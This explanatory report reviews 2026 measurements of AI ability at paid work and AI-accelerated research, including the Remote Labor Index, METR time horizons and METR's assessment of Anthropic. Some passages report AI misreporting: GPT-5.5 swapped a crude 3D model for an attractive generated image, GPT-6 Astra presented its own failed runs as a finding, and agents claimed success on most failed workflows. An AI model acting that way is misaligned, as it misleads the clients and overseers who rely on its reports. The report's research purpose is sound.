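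Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent that opens and examines both versions. The center adjusted the AI judge's pass mark until its results matched people's verdicts on four older models. The AI judge was far too lenient on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that people accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

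A bathroom renovation shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and the Center for AI Safety thinks agents are worst at operating such software. Agents are getting better at using software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests using a computer through its screen, up from 65.7% for an earlier model that took almost twice as long. But for now, a company that uses one AI to check another's work could badly overestimate how much of it a customer would accept.

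### Office tasks and whole jobs

AI was already doing much better on office tasks in February 2026, when Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published their comparison.

OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, most of which involve research and writing. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list while following international health standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. They preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work on 60% of tasks and called another 14% a tie. The combined figure, 74%, is the measure closest to the automation rate.

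APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI. Its 480 tasks cover investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The AI has to find the relevant information among files that include duplicates and documents about unrelated clients. Another AI then marks the answer against a list of facts that the answer should contain. The best model, Opus 4.6, scored 30%.

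| Test | Average time for a person | What the AI has to produce | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Mostly text and office files | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Mostly short written answers | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Mostly designs, video, audio and 3D models | 4% |

Several generations of models have come out since, so the first two scores are probably too low for today's AI, but the pattern across the tests still matters. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but not the highest score, partly because its writers revised the tasks to be harder for models. The Remote Labor Index seems hard mainly because models are worse with images and sound than with text.

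Brand and Burnham doubt that even a perfect score on all three tests would show that AI can take over a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, written it down and, on two of them, gathered every file the AI will need. The AI works from one set of instructions and submits one answer. It cannot ask the client what they meant, and it does not have to know the company's policies or what a colleague promised last week. They expect AI that scores highly to change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

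This objection applies least to tests of freelance work, since freelancers often get only a brief and some files. It is much more serious for GDPval, which covers jobs such as supervisor and account manager that involve more than answering isolated questions.

A newer test is meant to include some of what is missing. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes simulated nine-hour days in which responsibilities change and agents have to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days, but 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. These scores suggest that changing instructions are no longer an obstacle for every model, and that a firm using a cheaper model could get very different results from one using the best. They do not refute Brand and Burnham, because a simulation leaves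 out much of office life.

Models score much lower on harder tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Some of the failures come from safety filters, which can stop both models from attempting work in cybersecurity and biology. Kan and colleagues also criticise the practice of choosing fields by their share of the economy, as in tests like GDPval. They instead chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and left out industries such as government and real estate.

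Fable 5.2 therefore scores about 70%, 41% or 16% depending on who chose the work. None of these is the share of all paid work it can do. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Judging whether an AI meets it would take a fair sample of that work, and nobody has assembled one. The trend in scores on a fixed set of projects is more informative than any single score, if the conditions stay the same.

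### When Epoch tried to automate itself

An employer can avoid part of the sampling problem by testing AI on tasks from its own business. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, did a one-person version of this in *How close is AI to taking my job*, giving agents several tasks from his own job. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) then widened the test in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six leading models five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. In October 2026 the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

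The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style and still designed a chart too cluttered to read easily. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which a hurried manager could have published.

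A score of 65% could represent less than 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take a person most of the time. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work and has removed the task from the test. The finding that all the work failed therefore slightly understates what AI can do, because it covers only tasks that AI could not already do. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the remaining ones will always look unautomated, and the number removed will be a better measure of progress than the average score.

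In November, Hong (2026) published another round of tests, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation, and its research may be harder to automate than most office work. But its staff know AI well and had good reason to set the models up properly, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result.

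### How small gains could turn into large ones

Hong and colleagues say their result may explain why AI has had less economic effect than its test scores suggest. According to this threshold explanation, gains stay small until an employer can hand a task over to AI, as Epoch has begun to do with basic charts. The number of steps in a job helps explain why the threshold can be so sharp.

Imagine a job with 20 steps, all of which have to be right. If the AI has the same chance of getting each step right, and a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, then

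chance that the whole job is right = (chance that one step is right)²⁰

| Reliability per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If any mistake spoils a job, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail almost two in three jobs of about 20 steps. Cutting its mistakes from one step in 20 to one in 100 would more than double the number of jobs it completes. For the same reason, an AI can score well on Epoch's requirements and still produce no usable work. If a report had to meet ten requirements and the AI had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

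It also makes the Remote Labor Index scores look less erratic. If every project had 20 such steps, scores of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3% would correspond to mistakes on about 17%, 9% and 4% of steps, roughly halving each time. Halving the mistake rate once more would bring the score to about 65%. This shows how steady improvement in an AI could look like almost no progress and then a sudden leap, but it isn't a forecast, because the test's conditions have changed and real projects don't divide into 20 equal steps. Mazeika and colleagues saw some of the early progress in 2025, when judges compared different AIs' versions of the same project. Newer models generally did better, even though nearly all the work was unacceptable.

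However, real mistakes are not independent. If every step carried the same risk, longer projects would fail more often, but the Center for AI Safety finds that success on the Remote Labor Index stays level or rises slightly on projects that take professionals longer. The kind of work matters more. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or playtest a fast-moving game, both of which a professional can do quickly.

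When mistakes cluster like this, the average reliability per step can be a poor guide to how many jobs an AI will complete. An AI might be right on 95% of steps because it does 95% of jobs perfectly and fails completely at the rest. It would then complete 95% of jobs, not 36%. It could do the remaining 5% only after gaining a skill it lacks, so making it slightly more careful would not help. The AI would improve at one kind of work at a time, and an employer who needed only the kinds it still couldn't do would see no gain.

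The independence assumption may be more accurate for other work. In a January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The Center for AI Safety also accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in coding, where researchers commonly measure models by the length of task they can complete.

The formula also leaves out error correction. People aren't right 99.9% of the time either, but they complete long jobs because they notice their mistakes and fix them. If an AI reviewer caught four-fifths of the errors and the first agent fixed them, reliability per step would rise from 95% to 99%, and the chance of completing the 20-step job would rise from 36% to 82%. The Center for AI Safety found that its reviewing agent improved results. But an AI reviewer is likely to miss the same things as the agent whose work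 it reviews, just as the AI judge overrated GPT-5.5, so four-fifths is probably too optimistic for the errors that matter most.

Often an agent does not notice that anything is wrong. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis of failed office workflows in which a Claude Opus model reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. Newer models may report their failures more often, but Mollick finds that the remaining weaknesses of Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. That could make checking slower even as mistakes become rarer. One mistake can also lead to another, as when a bad setting led Astra to a false conclusion. The job has already failed at the first error, so later errors do not change the chance of success, but they leave more for someone to undo.

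A client's threshold depends on price as well as quality. Suppose a client spends $150 trying an AI on each project and, whenever it fails, hires a freelancer for $633, the average price on the Remote Labor Index.

| Automation rate | Average saving on freelancers | Cost of the AI | Net gain per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $16 | $150 | −$134 |
| 15.8% | $100 | $150 | −$50 |
| 41.3% | $261 | $150 | $111 |

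By this estimate, trying AI first would still have lost money in July 2026 but would have saved money by November. The $150 was Fable 5's spending limit, and many projects would cost less. But the table leaves out the cost of checking the work, and it uses the same success rate for expensive projects as for cheap ones. In October 2025, the 2.5% of projects that Manus completed were worth only 1.2% of the money. On a project costing $200, a 41.3% chance of success saves an average of $83, which is less than the $150 limit, so a client with small jobs would still do better to hire a person. Trying AI first would therefore start to save money at different times for different buyers, which would spread the gains out.

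The dates fit the threshold explanation fairly well. The chief executives PwC surveyed described the year to autumn 2025, when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects. McKinsey's respondents answered in May and June 2026, when the best published score was 4.17%. Even a well-organised company could not have handed much design or video work to AI in either period.

GDPval fits less well. By February 2026 experts preferred AI's work to a professional's on most of GDPval's tasks, yet few companies reported large gains from AI that summer. The main obstacle in that kind of work was probably what GDPval leaves out, such as working out what a document is for and finding the right files, or else companies' slowness to change, since it cannot have been the quality of the finished document.

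## How fast capability is growing, and AI's part in it

Models clearly got better at paid work during 2026, but the tests changed too, so test scores are a poor guide to the speed of progress. Researchers have built two measures for comparing models released years apart. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests. Both have risen fast, and in November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably because AI was doing part of the research. If that continues, AGI could arrive while most companies are still gaining little from AI.

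### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The current method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
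2. An AI agent attempts the same task six times.
3. After doing this for many tasks, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of less than two and a half minutes. An employer who needed that much reliability could hand over very little to a model with a four-hour horizon. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

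The time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, though people often take it to mean how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks about as long as its horizon, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

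METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. The people METR times are new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a new hire's first day than to a day's work by someone who knows the job. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is marked on its overall quality and not just on whether it passes an automatic check.

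METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, gave these growth rates in January 2026:

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

Growth seems to be speeding up, but the rates for shorter periods are based on fewer models and depend on which tasks METR includes. On the previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

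METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few were left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

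On 20 November 2026, METR updated its measurements to try to catch up with improving AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

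METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are already uncertain, and longer tasks make this problem worse because every attempt at a week-long task takes a professional a week. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than any one model's horizon, though ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of error. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's times suggest, and the true growth would be faster than the published figure.

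Growth in AI's time horizon by the same multiple doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models made most of the easier gains between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. Growth since then has required success on harder tasks, so it is more impressive than growth by the same multiple would have been before.

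### Putting many tests on one scale

An ordinary test is useful for comparing models only for a short time, because every model scores near zero at first and near 100% a few months or years later. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale so that researchers can compare models from different periods.

The idea comes from exams in which different pupils answer different questions. Each model has an ability and each test has a difficulty, and neither is known in advance. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once, using the rule

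expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose the slope is 1 and model A scores 50% on an old test but 12% on a new one. The new test must be about two units harder. If model B, which never took the old test, scores 50% on the new one, it must be about two units more able than A. Under the rule, B would have scored about 88% on the old test. With enough overlap between tests, the scale can extend across many generations of models.

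The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but that does not make GPT-5 15% more capable. "Twice as fast" on the index means twice as many points a year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that a point need not represent the same improvement everywhere on such a scale, whereas a degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. If points near the top are easier to gain, the index could rise faster even if capability did not.

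Agreement between several measures would partly answer this objection. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four by fitting different curves to early results and checking which curve best predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, which tests machine-learning code but allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suspects developers have not trained models for such conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

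FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, shows how quickly scores on a test of this kind can rise. QbitAI reported that the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

A leap like this can happen without any acceleration. If all the problems were equally hard and ability rose by the same amount each month, then under the rule above a model's score would rise from 5% to 26% after four months, 70% after eight and 94% after twelve. Those are not Tier 4's actual scores, but they show why people tend to expect a test to stay hard for years when models score 5% on it. They also show why Tier 4 is little help in predicting what comes next. It established that models could solve very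 hard problems with definite answers, and now that they can, it cannot measure whether they are still improving.

### What METR found at Anthropic

AI companies often use stronger models for their own research than the ones they release, and public tests cover only released models. METR therefore asked to study Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

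In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times that rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
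|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent speed-up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case 1.9 could be closer to the real improvement.

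The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump, with its Mythos family of models, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models rule out that reading, but they fit a compromise that dprkay (2026) proposes in *dprkay's Shortform*, with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, keeps adding to progress.

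METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If that figure is right, Anthropic's progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is very unsure of the 80%, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out one other explanation, faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training.

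Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public index scores alone are evidence of some acceleration, but its size is uncertain. The claim that AI caused most of it rests on METR's reading of evidence that nobody else outside Anthropic has published or analysed.

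METR had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate, and its staff had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that private report. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low,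 but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What agents can do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about what its agents do than about its overall speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers handed to agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to an estimated 46% in October.

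Success varied greatly with the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). Both kinds of task are technical, so the divide is not simply between coding and judgement. Researchers can also choose which tasks to delegate, so the figures understate the agents' improvement over the year if researchers began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak points.

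Few other employers could afford to use AI as heavily as OpenAI does. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to around $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models. Its researchers have almost unlimited access to AI and work at a company that knows how to use it, yet their agents still fail at most tasks of a few hours. A firm with cheaper models and less expertise would presumably do worse on comparable work.

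Naam (2026) argues from such figures, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam converted index scores into the horizons they imply at 80% reliability and compared these with success rates inside the companies. For the same models, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

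Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of 80%. Real work includes tasks that are badly described or impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would look very short. METR removes faulty tasks before testing, but an employer has to deal with them, so Naam's comparison is a fair warning against reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of delegated work. Like METR's results on judgement, it suggests that capability is growing fastest in the kind of task that researchers find easiest to measure.

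### How faster research could lead to AGI

Most of the ways AI might change the economy depend on other companies buying it, trusting it and reorganising around it, but AI research does not. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, and its own researchers decide which checks to require. If the model helps them build a better one, the laboratory benefits even if no other company has changed how it works. This is the main reason to think that AGI could arrive while business returns are flat. However, the laboratory still needs enough money for computing power, and the argument is weaker if models can learn some essential skills only from use in real firms.

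Faster progress could bring the expected date of AGI much closer, even without a runaway process. Someone who thought in December 2026 that AGI was six years away at the old pace would expect it in three years, around the end of 2029, if the pace doubled.

Acceleration could even sustain itself, with each improvement making the next one come sooner. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement takes more work than the last because the easy ideas are found first. The first effect outweighs the second if every doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) more than doubles software efficiency (the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do).

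To see why, imagine that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. The total so far is 100 units of work, and the AI adds 100 units a year, so the total reaches 200 after a year. Doubling it again takes another 200 units. If efficiency has doubled by the end of that year, the AI adds 200 units a year and needs one more year. If efficiency has tripled, it adds 300 a year and needs only eight months. The table continues the calculation, assuming for simplicity that efficiency rises only at the end of each stage.

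| What each doubling of effort does to efficiency | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it 1.5 times | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months |
| Doubles it | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Triples it | 12 months | 8 months | about 5 months |

In the top row, progress slows even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it. In the bottom row, each stage is shorter than the one before, until something else runs out.

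METR's estimate does not show which row Anthropic is in. If AI made researchers ten times as productive once and then stopped improving, total research effort would eventually be about ten times what it would have been without AI, or 3.3 extra doublings. Anthropic's progress would speed up for a while as those doublings accumulated, then return to its old rate. Only a speed-up that lasts or grows, without faster growth in staff or chips, would suggest that AI's contribution is still increasing.

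Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to be about ten times faster to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The reasoning starts from the fact that better ideas are only one source of progress, the other being more computing power for training. If growth in computing power used to supply between a third and a half of all progress, and carries on at the same rate, better ideas have to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for anything from two to three. Finding ideas in turn takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

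speed of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

and with the same computing power, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. That gives a range of four to nine. Cotra raises it to about ten because a year of faster progress has already used up many of the easier ideas.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well. But METR's experiments with developers give good reason to distrust such reports, and even the technical workers it surveyed in spring 2026 reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The survey covered many employers and weaker models, so it does not refute Cotra's figure, but the gap between the two is very wide.

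Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but adds that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the eightfold figure into several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the extra code was as good and as concise as the old code. Other METR staff disagree with the assumptions.

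If researchers are only two or three times as productive, then labour matters more than Cotra assumes, much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from something other than AI, or the index overstates general progress. The first would make further acceleration easier, and either of the other two would make METR's result less important than it looks.

### What could slow it down

Computing power is the most obvious limit. In Cotra's formula, 100 times the labour on the same chips gives only ten times the speed. Limited computing power also makes self-sustaining acceleration harder to achieve. The table is based on the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research. If experiments need computing power as much as labour, and the supply of computing power stays fixed, doubling efficiency multiplies research by only 1.4. Each doubling of cumulative effort then has to quadruple efficiency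 for acceleration to sustain itself.

The true requirement probably lies between doubling and quadrupling, because more efficient software also means many experiments need less compute. Laboratories are also adding chips, so progress can continue even if the condition fails, but it would then depend on how fast they can buy more chips.

Experiments take time as well as chips. Suppose a project needs four weeks of thinking and coding and four weeks of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4.4 weeks instead of eight, which is only 1.8 times as fast overall. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by running experiments in parallel, trying ideas on smaller models and stopping hopeless runs early, which an agent that monitors training runs would help with. But some results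 show up only in large models, so researchers still have to wait for those runs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) similarly warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is the best evidence against these first two objections, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so other researchers cannot tell how closely METR looked at chips or waiting times.

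Developers also can't easily train models to do research well when its results, like those of a product launch, take a long time to check. It may take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The larger estimates depend heavily on whether AI can speed up choosing directions and judging results. If that work takes up a fifth of a researcher's time and AI cannot speed it up, the researcher can never become more than five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to help with at least nine-tenths of the job. Cotra describes it as researchers doing everything ten times as fast, including thinking. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that models could not design one useful test of AI, a fairly ordinary task for METR's own researchers. However, METR gave that task to public models,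 and Anthropic's staff have stronger ones. If the next few public models begin to produce tests that METR wants to use, a tenfold speed-up at the leading laboratories will be much easier to believe.

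## Abilities that may be missing from current models

Faster research brings AGI closer only if it gives models abilities they now lack. Several well-known critics think models lack one ability that human workers have, though they disagree about which. They think this explains both why companies gain so little from AI and why AGI is further away than its builders believe. Patel thinks the missing ability is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job, without retraining by the developer.

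### Why models do not learn on the job

A language model's abilities depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. When someone uses the model, it generates a reply from a text called the context, which contains the request, any documents and the conversation so far. This doesn't change the parameters. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction is added to the context and can improve the next reply. A new session starts with an empty context and the same parameters, so the model no longer has the correction.

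Developers have good reasons to keep the parameters fixed. One model serves many customers, so a lesson from one firm's confidential files could change the answers another firm gets. Training on a narrow batch of new material can also damage older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The developer would also have to repeat its safety tests after every change. A firm can pay to train its own copy further, but this usually takes many more examples than a new colleague would need.

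In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel describes spending perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools for the podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. These were all short tasks involving only language. Patel rated the models five out of ten at them and still hired people, because the people got better. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions became useful after about four rewrites, but by the next session it had lost what it had picked up about Patel's style. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, a method that would never teach anyone to play, however good the instructions became.

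An invented example shows how this could make business gains level off. A new employee needs two hours of correction in the first week and 10% less each week after that, while an AI needs one hour every week. The AI needs less correction than the employee in each of the first seven weeks, and its total is lower through week 16. After a year, the employee has needed about 20 hours of correction and the AI 52. A two-month pilot would therefore favour the AI, but its advantage would disappear with longer use. Better models arrive every few months and reduce the correction needed each week, but a new model has no more information about the firm than the old one did.

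### What notes can replace

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the saxophone comparison is fair. A model can read hundreds of thousands of words of instructions at once, search through far more, and write programs to do the parts that are hard for it. A teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as necessary. If four rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a few dozen and put them into the context at the start of every session. Mowshowitz agrees that nobody has solved continual learning, but expects to get much of its benefit by other means.

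Saved examples do not always work, as Epoch AI found with Fable 5.1's cluttered chart.

The size of the context window is another limit. Someone who reads at 250 words a minute for eight hours takes in 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. A context of a million tokens would hold about six days of this reading, while six months would need around 20 million. People also forget most of what they read, but they tend to remember what matters for the job. A model with a full context has to choose what to write down before it is clear what it will need later.

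Patel ran into this problem with Claude Code, which condenses a long session into a summary. It sometimes undid an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment, as programmers do for each other. That works for code, where most of what matters is already text, but it would help less with a video editor's sense of when a clip has gone on too long.

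ARC-AGI-3, which tests an AI on unfamiliar games without telling it the rules, gives a rough measure of how much information a model loses by relying on notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running the test. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter, the developer's software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when the session gets long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores from the standard set-up for three newer models, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives the other figure for Fable 5.2, presumably also from an adapter.

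| Model | With only its own notes | With its reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Patel was right that written notes lose a lot of information, though Fable 5.2's notes seem to lose much less than Argon's. The loss also costs money. GPT-6 Astra used 49% fewer tokens when the software preserved its reasoning than when it didn't, on games it solved both ways.

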